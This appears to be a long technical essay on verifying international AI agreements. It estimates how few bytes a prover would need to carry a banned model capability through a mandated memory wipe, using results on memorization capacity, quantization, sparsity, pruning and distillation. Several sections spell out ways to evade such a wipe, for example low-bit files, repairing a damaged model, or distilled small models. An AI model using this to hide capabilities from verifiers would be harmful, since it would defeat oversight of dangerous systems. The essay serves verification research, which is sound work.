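The rewards take up little space, but rebuilding R1-Zero from them would take a lot of compute, because a prover would have to repeat the run with the same random choices and generate all 5.3 million attempts again. It might not need the rewards at all, since a program can score the attempts again from an answer key. Under frequent wipes, a prover would more likely need to store the change in the weights itself, which takes more bytes, as measured adapter sizes confirm.

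### How much a parameter can hold

When a capability depends on facts that the approved model lacks, the number of those facts limits how small the surviving data can be. Researchers have measured how many such facts a model can hold by training it on information it cannot infer.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so a string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Encoding a string takes all 704 bits with a model that has learned nothing, and almost none with a model that has memorised it. The reduction in bits is the amount the model has stored. The researchers gave each model larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount stored stopped rising.

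The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for weights stored in 16 bits. It rose only to 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra precision stored no additional data. A 13.7 MB model with 6.86 million parameters held about 3.1 MB of random strings. This suggests that trained weights have a lot of unused capacity, though only measured compression can establish how much of it a prover could remove.

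*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the same procedure with its own family of models and obtains about 0.8 bits per parameter from 96 training runs. The two results differ by a factor of more than four, so each is an amount that particular models reached with particular training, not a universal constant. Morris and colleagues say the same of their own figure, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

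*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested something closer to ordinary knowledge, using invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on every fact 1,000 times, and about 1 when trained on every fact only 100 times. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training did not lower the 2-bit capacity. Reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so halving the file from 8 bits to 4 lost nearly two-thirds of the knowledge in a model filled to capacity.

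Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a minimum size. Each person's details contain about 47.6 bits, and for a million people, specifying which of all possible names are used adds about 7.3 bits per person. A model that recalls everything about a million people must therefore occupy at least 55 million bits, or 6.9 MB. This holds for any architecture and any amount of computation, because there are fewer possible files below that size than possible sets of people. Their experiments suggest that about 30 million parameters are enough in practice, or 30 MB at 8 bits each.

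The proof needs the facts to be random. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that no minimum can exist for a particular set of facts, because somebody could build those facts into the program that runs the model. The same problem arises for a wipe whenever the facts are already in the approved model or in data the machines can read. The minimum is therefore useful for unpublished information, such as the results of secret experiments, but much less useful for public knowledge or general skill.

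*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relationship in reverse. For a model that outsiders can't inspect, it estimates the number of parameters from how many facts the model can recall, taking 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range. A verifier could make a similar estimate for a forbidden model, but that estimate would apply only if the dangerous capability required all that knowledge.

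### Size against accuracy

A prover may also accept a worse model in exchange for a smaller one. Rate-distortion theory describes this tradeoff between the rate, which is the number of bits used to store each value, and the distortion, which is the error in the recovered values. *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (2019) defines the rate-distortion function R(D) as the smallest number of bits that keeps the distortion within D.

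For independent values that follow a bell curve with variance σ², and with D as the average squared error,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D)

Each additional bit per value cuts the smallest possible squared error to a quarter. With 4 bits per value, the error can be as low as 1/256 of the variance. If weights behaved like this, the first few bits would remove most of the error, which is consistent with developers being able to store weights in far fewer than 16 bits.

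An error in the weights matters only if it makes the model worse. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) therefore measures distortion with the cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits (−log₂ p) the model needs to encode its training data. It looks for the simplest set of weights that keeps the distortion within a chosen limit. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) concludes that a model compressed as far as the theory allows must be sparse, with many of its weights equal to zero.

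*Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) derives a minimum number of bits for a given distortion and proves that linear models, which are much simpler than language models, can be compressed to that minimum. Such minimums apply to reproducing a particular trained network, and they assume a distribution for its weights. A prover could get below them by training a smaller network with the same ability, or by using the approved model to supply part of the answer.

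### Why verifiers rarely get a minimum

A successful demonstration gives an upper bound on the bytes needed. If somebody stores a capability in 10 MB, the smallest possible size is at most 10 MB and could be far less. A verifier would like a proven lower bound, a number of bytes below which no prover can recover the capability with a given amount of compute.

Nearly all the available evidence gives upper bounds on the smallest size. The 125 KB in the fine-tuning example is one, and so is the size of every compressed file. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* explicitly describes its results as upper bounds. It reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and another choice of parameters might do better.

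Lower bounds are scarce because a proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. No general procedure can do this, since Kolmogorov proved that description length is uncomputable. A simple argument does give one lower bound for any capability. Suppose k surviving bits are enough to recover a capability with computation C. A prover with no surviving bits could try all 2^k possibilities, testing each result, at a total cost of 2^k × C. If C₀ is the least computation that could produce the capability without surviving data, then 2^k × C can't be less than C₀, so

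k ≥ log₂(C₀ / C)

Even if recovery took only a ten-millionth of C₀, the bound would require just 24 bits, or three bytes, because it treats each surviving bit as equivalent to a doubling of computation. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) discusses a version of description length by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that does the same, adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

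Much stronger lower bounds exist for some artificial learning problems. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) considers a learner trying to discover a secret string of n bits. Each sample picks random positions in the string and reveals whether the number of ones there is odd or even. Raz proves that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many samples. A 1,000-bit secret fits in 125 bytes, but the threshold for learning it is 5 KB. *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation* (Wu, Wang and Deng, 2026) finds a smaller gap between storing and learning an average in d dimensions from noisy samples. At a fixed accuracy, storing the answer takes on the order of d bits, but learning it from the fewest possible samples takes on the order of d log d.

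These theorems support the idea that an unfinished training run needs more memory than its result, but their assumptions don't match a wipe. Raz's learner can't look at a sample again unless it has stored it, whereas a data centre can usually reread its training data. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) covers learners that read the data a fixed number of times, for which the memory requirements can be weaker. The theorems also assume that the learner's memory is limited at every step, but under daily wipes the prover's memory is limited only at the moment of the wipe. In Raz's problem, the prover could collect enough samples and solve for the secret within a day. A theorem about learners that lose nearly all their memory at intervals would be more useful to a verifier.

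Without such a theorem, the closest substitute is a record of failed attempts. If many capable teams try to fit a capability into fewer bytes and stop at about the same size, the true minimum is probably not far below that size, at least for methods now known. This evidence is weaker than a proof and can go out of date. The smallest known size can only fall, and a new compression method or training algorithm can lower it suddenly.

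## How far can a model's weights be compressed?

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per weight, then compress it so it needs less memory and runs faster. The same methods would shrink the file a prover has to carry through a wipe. How far the weights can be compressed depends mostly on what the model still has to do afterwards. A compressed model may answer exam questions as well as the original and still fail at work that takes an hour.

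### Rounding weights to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short grid. The file stores a code for the grid position, plus a scale that stretches the grid to fit the weights. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, describes a common format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scale:

recovered weight = grid value × scale

Two bits give four codes, so the grid has four values. If these are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and the scale is 0.4, the only possible weights are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Four weights would round like this:

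| Original weight | Code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 11 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| −0.13 | 01 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| 0.07 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.13 |
| −0.58 | 00 | −0.60 | −0.02 |

The codes take 8 bits, and the original weights took 64. The format also stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 2.5 bits per weight.

The average squared error in the example is about 10% of the average squared weight. For weights that follow a bell curve, the rate-distortion formula allows an error as low as 6.25% of the variance at 2 bits per weight. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) notes that trellis codes, which choose the rounded values of neighbouring weights jointly, already reach 6.9%. A perfect code with the same error would save only about 0.07 bits per weight. Better grids can therefore reduce the error only slightly, and recent progress has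 come from deciding where the errors should fall.

A layer multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results, so errors in different weights can cancel. With inputs of 1, 1, 1 and −1, the original weights in the table give 0.94 and the rounded ones give 1.20. Rounding 0.07 to −0.20 instead of the nearer 0.20 gives 0.80, which is closer to the original result. GPTQ, a widely used method, exploits this by adjusting the remaining weights after it rounds each one. Newer methods also give more bits to the parts of a model where errors do the most harm.

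As a result, the advertised number of bits per weight is often too low. According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, a "2-bit" version of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 averages 2.8 bits per weight, and a "4-bit" version averages 5.2. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* describes a "1-bit" file of about 75 GB, down from 355 GB at 16 bits. That is more than 3 bits per weight, because the file keeps large lookup tables at 4 bits. A verifier should rely on the file's size instead of its label.

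### Compressing a finished model or training a low-bit one

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. The developer runs the model on sample text, called calibration data, to find which rounding errors matter. This takes very little computation compared with training. In quantization-aware training, the developer trains the model with rounded weights, so the weights can adapt to the rounding.

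*Researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua Propose 1.58-Bit AI Model* describes how the developers trained BitNet b1.58. At each step, they rounded the weights in most layers to −1, 0 or +1, ran the model with the rounded weights, and applied the corrections to a precise copy of the weights. They kept the precise copy because many corrections were too small to move a rounded weight to the next value. A weight with three possible values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and engineers call models with such weights ternary.

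Low-bit training makes the finished model very small, which reduces the number of bytes needed to carry it through a wipe. It doesn't do the same for an unfinished run, because the developer still needs the higher-precision copy of the weights to continue training.

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a two-billion-parameter ternary model trained on four trillion tokens performed on par with leading full-precision open models of similar size. *The Existence Proof*, a newsletter essay, gives the model's size as 0.4 GB and its average benchmark score as 55.0. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a conventional model of about 3 GB at 16 bits, averages 55.7. Compressed to 4 bits after training, it takes up 0.7 GB and scores 51 to 52. The ternary model scores higher than this 4-bit version in little more than half the space, although it has more parameters.

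Other projects have also adopted this approach. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) cites BitCPM-CANN, a 2026 project by the open-source group OpenBMB to train 1.58-bit models on Ascend chips. Bonsai 27B comes in versions that average 1.71 and 1.125 bits per weight and take up about 5.8 and 3.8 GB.

*Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) stresses that training a ternary model and converting a finished one are fundamentally different problems, so BitNet's results don't show that a prover could turn an existing 16-bit model into an equally good ternary one. Low-bit training can also aim for less extreme compression. Google released 4-bit versions of its Gemma 3 models made with quantization-aware training. In Unsloth's tests on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 12-billion-parameter version took up 7.5 GB and scored 67.07%, against 67.15% at 16 bits.

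### Four bits

Most recent tests find little or no loss in performance at 4 bits per weight. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał tested other people's compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026. The 4-bit file took up 17 GB, down from 55 GB. It matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

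Some developers now release their models with 4-bit weights. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits, but according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3* the released version takes 1.56 TB. So the verifier can't assume that a prover would start with a 16-bit file.

Some evidence is less favourable to 4-bit compression. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which it reduced performance on tool use by 1% to 3% but accuracy in real-world applications by 10% to 15%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents may reach the same final accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. The effect also varies by model. According to *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, Llama 3.1 8B gets noticeably worse at 4 bits, while Qwen2, released around the same time, degrades much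 less.

### Between three bits and two

Below 4 bits per weight, the compression method makes a large difference. Kim compressed Qwen3.8-27B to 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 bits per weight, in files of 10.1, 8.4 and 6.8 GB, and tested them on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls on average. The original solved 44 tasks, the 3.0-bit version 47, the 2.5-bit version 46 and the 2.0-bit version 33. Each model had one attempt per task, so the test could have missed a loss of about five points in the two larger files.

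Other files of similar size did much worse. Kim cites Unsloth's results for two other 2.5-bit versions of the same model, which solved 54% and 42% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. A 3-bit version made with another method nearly matched the original on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, scoring 96.9% against 97.7%. But it solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks.

Kim attributes the gap partly to calibration on short passages of web text. The new method instead calibrates on records of the original model working as an agent, and counts errors only on the tokens that model wrote. Otherwise, long tool outputs and file contents could dominate the calibration. The method also gives more bits to the parts of the output layer that produce likely tokens.

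Small errors matter more in long tasks because they accumulate. Suppose rounding adds a 0.1% chance, at each tool call, of a mistake that ruins the task. Over 150 calls, that would ruin 14% of tasks, and a 1% chance would ruin 78%. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are too high, but the accumulation of errors helps explain how a compressed model can do well on AIME and badly on DeepSWE.

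A compressed model may also never finish reasoning. *RTAQ* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied three mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. When models compressed to about 2 bits finished reasoning, they were usually almost as accurate as the originals. But they often never finished, which caused up to 47% of the remaining errors for models compressed with GPTQ.

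Choi and colleagues traced the decision to stop to about 2% of the experts. They kept these at 3 bits and the rest at an average of 2. The three models retained 94% to 98% of their original average accuracy. The largest loss on any test was 7.4 points, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which fell from 77.6% to 70.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The experts' memory shrank from 64.4 to 10.3 GB, or about 2.6 bits per weight rather than 2, because codes and scales don't pack perfectly.

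The results above are better than those from earlier in 2026, though on different models. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compressed Mixtral 8x7B from 96.8 GB to 19.3 GB at 3 bits, and the model's average score on eight mostly easy tests fell from 72.7% to 70.9%. At 2 bits, or 13.1 GB, the average fell to 58.7%, or to 62.6% when the more important experts got a larger share of the bits. *GEMQ* (2026) reports an average of 53.8% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 2 bits, compared with 64.2% for the original.

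### One bit and below

A format can use fewer than 1.58 bits per weight by allowing only some combinations of values. Unsloth's smallest standard format stores every eight weights as one code, which selects one of 2,048 patterns of −1, 0 and +1 out of a possible 6,561. This takes 1.56 bits per weight, including scales. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* describes formats with fewer patterns, the smallest of which has 256 and takes 1.19 bits per weight.

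Migdał found that Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to 6.2 GB, scored around or below random guessing on GPQA Diamond. More reasoning lowered its score, because the model more often used up its token allowance and returned no answer. Unsloth itself advises against using the 1-bit versions of this model as agents, since they loop or fail to call tools, although it says they retain general knowledge.

Yet Kim's 2.0-bit file is only 0.6 GB larger, and it scored 86% on AIME and solved three-quarters as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. The two files were tested on different benchmarks, but the comparison suggests that the point of collapse depends on the compression method as well as the file size, so it could move again.

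Much larger models have done better at low precision. In Unsloth's tests on DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot fell from 71.6% to 69.7% at 4 bits, 65.8% at 2 bits and 55.7% at 1 bit. Unsloth also measured how often compressed versions of Kimi K3 had the same most likely next token as the original. They matched on 90% of tokens at 861 GB, 79% at 594 GB and 66% at about 466 GB, the last in the 1.19-bit format.

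The model card *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports that an even smaller community version of K3 fits in 330 GB, or 0.94 bits per parameter. The card lists scores of 92.5% on AIME (96% for the full model) and 79.5% on MMLU (85% for the full model), and the same scores as the full model on two easier tests. The uploader has not published the method, and compression damage is least likely to show on short tests like these. But the result is hard to dismiss, because anyone with enough memory can download the file and check it.

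A verifier that wants to know what survives compression needs results on the dangerous tasks themselves, because agreement between tokens is a poor substitute. *auto-bench* (Schwartz, 2026) tested compressed versions of a two-billion-parameter model on a single programming problem and found that the usual measure of how far predictions had drifted did not predict success. Some compressed versions did better than the original, though this may be noise because each had only eight attempts.

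| Model | Compressed size | Bits per weight | Test | Compressed score | Original score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 GB | 5.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No measurable loss | | Migdał |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.1 GB | 3.0 | DeepSWE | 47 of 113 | 44 of 113 | Kim |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.4 GB | 2.5 | DeepSWE | 46 of 113 | 44 of 113 | Kim |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8 GB | 2.0 | DeepSWE | 33 of 113 | 44 of 113 | Kim |
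| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | GPQA Diamond | About chance | About 89% | Migdał |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.3 GB (experts only) | 2.6 | LiveCodeBench | 70.2% | 77.6% | Choi and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 330 GB | 0.94 | AIME | 92.5% | 96% | *Kimi K3 GGUF* |

### Lossless compression and sparsity

Lossless compression makes a file smaller without changing any weight. It works on 16-bit weights because the usual format wastes space on the exponent, which sets a number's rough size. Each number has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent and 7 for its remaining digits. Most weights are similar in size, so nearly all of them share a few exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) measured the information in the exponents of three models at 2.57 to 2.74 bits, which would reduce each weight from 16 bits to about 10.6. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) achieves most of this reduction in practice. A 2 TB model would shrink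 to about 1.4 TB.

These savings don't add to those from quantization, since a quantized file has already replaced the separate exponents with shared scales. Lossless compression can still help a little, because some grid values are more common than others. But the rate-distortion bound applies to every way of coding the weights, including a final lossless step, and the best 2-bit codes are already within about 0.07 bits of it.

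Sparsity means setting many weights to zero and storing only the rest. The file also has to record which weights are zero. If a fraction z of them are zero and each of the others takes b bits, the cost is

bits per weight = H(z) + (1 − z) × b

where H(z) is the number of bits per weight needed to record the positions. When half the weights are zero, H is 1 bit. A 4-bit model would then take 3 bits per weight, a saving of a quarter, and a 2-bit model would still take 2 bits. If 90% were zero, a 4-bit model would take only 0.87 bits per weight, provided it still worked with a tenth of its weights.

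Ternary models, whose weights take only three values including zero, leave little room for further compression. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examined 29 of them and found that 51.5% of the weights in the sparsest were zero. Its storage layout uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and another for the sign if it isn't, which comes to 2 − z bits per weight, where z is the fraction of weights that are zero. For the sparsest model this is 1.485 bits, about 6% below the 1.585 bits needed if all three values were equally common. If positive and negative weights are equally common, the formula above puts the minimum at 1.484 bits, so a better layout could save almost nothing more.

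Removing whole parts of a model can shrink it further. A second community card for Kimi K3 reports no significant loss from removing 7.1% of the experts in a 1-bit version.

### Why heavily trained models lose more

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) measures how much compression after training increases a model's prediction error. The increase, δ, follows a formula of this form:

δ ≈ C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

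D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the bits per weight. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The damage grows with training data, shrinks with model size, and multiplies by the same factor with each bit per weight removed. The suggested reason is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more. A model holding about 3.5 bits of memorised data per parameter, the average that Morris and colleagues measured, cannot keep all of it in a 2-bit file. Past a certain amount of data, further training makes the compressed model worse.

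Kim measured a similar rate of increase. The average squared error in the weights rises about fourfold with each bit removed, so the method assumes that compressing a module to 2 bits does about 3.9 times as much damage as compressing it to 3. In Unsloth's figures for Kimi K3, the drift in the model's predictions grows about fivefold per bit between 2.5 and 1.3 bits. Because the loss at 4 bits is very small, growth at these rates produces the pattern Migdał saw, in which performance is stable, then dips, then collapses.

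The formula also suggests that the largest models should tolerate the fewest bits per weight. If developers trained both Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3 on 20 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have had about 740 training tokens per parameter and the larger one about 7. At around 1.7 or 1.8 bits per weight, K3 matched its original on 79% of tokens and Qwen3.8-27B on about 72%. These results fit the prediction, although the models differ in design and the K3 comparison uses a 4-bit version as the original.

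Researchers disagree about whether the penalty for training at low precision grows with the amount of training data. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters, and the reduction depends only on precision. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the penalty for 4-bit weights also grows with the amount of training data. A law that includes the amount of data and the number of weights sharing a scale predicted the penalty with an error of 5.2%, compared with 19.3% for earlier laws.

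The models in *1-Bit Wonder* were trained on between 2 and 63 tokens per parameter, whereas BitNet b1.58 2B4T was trained on about 2,000. The *1-Bit Wonder* results therefore provide little evidence about small models trained on enormous amounts of text, which are the ones most likely to fit in residual memory.

### A trillion-parameter model

For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula for size in bytes gives these figures:

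| Bits per weight | Size | Multiple of 1 GiB | Closest evidence on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 1,863 | None, since this is the usual training precision |
| 4 | 500 GB | 466 | Little or none in most tests of recent models |
| 2 | 250 GB | 233 | Qwen3.8-27B solved a quarter fewer DeepSWE tasks |
| 1 | 125 GB | 116 | Kimi K3 lost 3.5 points on AIME at 0.94 bits; Qwen3.8-27B collapsed at 1.8 |

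Real files are usually somewhat larger than the number of weights times the nominal bits per weight, because they also store scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Unsloth's versions of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 take 4.9 TB at 16 bits, 657 GB at a nominal 2 bits, and 508 GB or 397 GB for two versions at a nominal 1 bit.

To fit a trillion parameters into 1 GiB, the prover would need to store each one in less than a hundredth of a bit. No published method comes close, so the prover could not compress the weights of a complete trillion-parameter model enough to carry it through a wipe that leaves only 1 GiB. A rack may have 110 TB of spare flash, which would hold 55 uncompressed copies of the model.

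Between these extremes, compression can decide whether a limit works. If each of a rack's 18 trays kept 1 GiB, the total would be about 19 GB. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B is almost three times that size, but two copies of Kim's 2.5-bit file would fit. At 2.5 bits per parameter, 1 GiB holds about 3.4 billion parameters.

### Losses that a prover might accept

Commercial users have little reason to choose a model that gets stuck in loops or solves a quarter fewer tasks when a slightly larger file avoids these problems. A prover trying to break an agreement might accept both faults if it would otherwise lose the model.

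Where software can check the result, as it can for much programming work, the prover could run a damaged model several times and keep an answer that passes. This would take less computing than it seems, because Choi and colleagues found that their compressed model generated text about twice as fast as the original, and Migdał found that a 2-bit version generated only about a quarter more tokens than the original on tasks that both solved. Repeated attempts help much less when good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, as with advice about a slow physical experiment.

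Whether a compressed model's remaining ability is still dangerous depends on the approved model. Unsloth lists DeepSWE scores of 42.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13.3% for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size. Kim's 2.0-bit version of the newer model, a 6.8 GB file, solved 29% of the tasks, more than twice the older model's score, though the tests used different software. If an agreement approved the older model and banned the newer one, this file would carry much of the banned advantage through the wipe, despite a loss of ability that most customers would reject. If the approved model scored 35%, the same file would offer no advantage on this test.

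Some of the damage can also be repaired. Kim's first 2.0-bit file scored 77.3% on AIME. Tuning its scales and a few other numbers on more varied text raised the score to 86.0% without changing the file's size, and Kim expects that training more of the weights could recover the rest. A prover could do this work before the wipe, so it would add nothing to the recovery compute.

Repairing the model after the wipe might take little computation. If the original training used ten trillion tokens and a billion more restored the lost ability, the repair would take about a ten-thousandth of the original computation, or less than ten minutes on the machines that completed the original run in 60 days. Repair would take longer for tasks that need reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate long attempts. Training also can't restore facts that the rounding erased unless the machines can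 get data that contains them.

The observed failures look more like damaged habits than lost facts. Choi and colleagues found that many of the errors came from the model failing to stop generating text, and Unsloth says that its 1-bit Qwen3.8-27B keeps general knowledge but loses the ability to call tools. Further training is likely to repair such habits more easily than it could replace lost knowledge.

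For a whole model, a cautious verifier should therefore count about 125 GB per trillion parameters, or 1 bit each, which is a quarter of the size of a 4-bit file. This isn't a lower bound, since the 330 GB version of Kimi K3 uses slightly less than 1 bit per parameter.

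## How small a model can have the capability?

Compression stores the same model in fewer bits. A prover could instead train a smaller model to do the one thing it wants to keep, and save that. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes

8 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 × 10⁹ bytes, or 4 GB

A 4 GB model is less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model, which takes 500 GB at the same 4-bit precision. The prover would train the small model before the wipe, so it would be ready to run afterwards without any compute to recover the capability. Early models of this size were weak, but developers have learned to fit much more ability into 4 GB.

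### How distillation works

Developers often make capable small models by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). The developer collects questions of the kind the student should handle. The teacher answers them, usually writing out its reasoning, and the developer discards answers that fail a check. The student has normally already been trained on ordinary text. It then learns from the remaining answers by predicting each token from the ones before it.

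The simplest version uses only the teacher's text. A richer version also uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. At each position, training then reduces

Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum is 0.12 bits, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. A student that sees only the text learns which token the teacher picked, and needs many more examples to learn how plausible the others were.

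In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method to merge two teachers, one trained for skill and one for safety, into a single model with 501 billion parameters.

The student copies the teacher's behaviour on the chosen questions, not the teacher's weights, so the size it needs depends more on the task than on the teacher. But a student can be too small to learn the task, as the 7-billion-parameter model was in the earlier elicitation experiment.

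### Removing whole parts of a model

Structured pruning deletes whole units of a network, such as layers, neurons or experts. The remaining weights form an ordinary smaller model, so the file doesn't have to record where individual weights were removed. The developer runs the model on sample text, scores each unit by how much it contributes, deletes the units with the lowest scores, and may then retrain the model to recover lost performance.

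Mixture-of-experts models are natural candidates for shrinking, because a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. Reflection AI's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for any one token, or less than 5%. *REAP the Experts* (2025) removes the experts that contribute least to each layer's output and leaves the rest unchanged. The pruned models keep high accuracy on a wide range of text-generation tasks. Similar experts can also be merged, but the router can then no longer control them separately, which causes an error that no choice of merged weights can remove.

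The paper recommends pruning to make models specialised in one domain. If the sample text comes from a single field, the method keeps the experts that the field uses. A verifier who goes by the size of a general model may therefore overestimate how large a model a prover needs for one narrow ability.

Expert pruning also has a limit. If Reflection AI removed every expert beyond the number that each token uses, Beam would probably lose most of its knowledge and still have about 23.4 billion parameters, which would take up 11.7 GB at 4 bits each or 2.9 GB at 1 bit. Shrinking Beam to a gibibyte would require changing how the model works and retraining it, which is close to distilling a new one.

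### From DeepSeek's students to the models of 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with several students, which were smaller existing models it had trained on R1's answers. At 4 bits per parameter, R1 would take about 336 GB and its 32-billion-parameter student about 16 GB. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists many small models' scores on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The sizes in this table come from applying the 4-bit formula to Epoch AI's parameter counts.

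| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Size at 4 bits | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8.0 | 4.0 GB | 30% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 | 16.5 GB | 47% | 70% |
| R1 student, 32B | January 2025 | 33 | 16.5 GB | 62% | 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 15 | 7.5 GB | 60% | 77% |
| R1 student, 8B | May 2025 | 8.2 | 4.1 GB | 61% | 74% |
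| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 | 2.1 GB | 61% | 52% |

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, built on a Qwen2.5 model, scored 15 points higher than the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 on GPQA Diamond, where long reasoning helps a lot, and 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, DeepSeek used an updated R1 to train an 8-billion-parameter student that nearly matched the larger one on both tests in a quarter of the space. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B then matched the 8-billion-parameter student on GPQA Diamond in half the space, but scored 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro. This is an early sign that broad knowledge is harder to fit into a small model than reasoning.

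Using data like these, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, against 75% for OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier. Epoch AI's running list of its findings, *Open-weight models*, contains no later measurement for consumer cards.

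Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, which appears in Epoch AI's table, may be an example. It scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024 with 14 billion parameters, while GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% in June 2023. At 4 bits per parameter, Phi-3 Medium would take 7 GB and GPT-4 would take 900 GB. But in blind comparisons on the website LMArena, users rated GPT-4 higher, by a margin that implies they would prefer its answer about 60% of the time.

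The lag does not seem to have grown for the small models of 2026, at least on GPQA Diamond. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger model Muse. It scores 83.5%, and the similarly sized Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B score 85.7% and 84.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025, a year before Muse Glimmer's release. About 2 billion of Muse Glimmer's parameters process images, so the part that handles text would take 14 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

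Two releases from November 2026 are smaller still or stronger for their size. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* announces a 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B for agentic work. Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, reports that the company's new 26-billion-parameter model beats Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests at about a sixth of the cost per task. At 4 bits per weight, it would take 13 GB. Inkling 2 Mini passes its input through some of the same layers more than once, so it does more computation per stored weight. Such a model can take up fewer bytes by computing longer on each answer, and a memory wipe doesn't prevent that.

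### Capability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, gave this trend a name and a rate in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective parameters are the number that a reference series of models would need to reach the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The law states that the highest density available at time t follows

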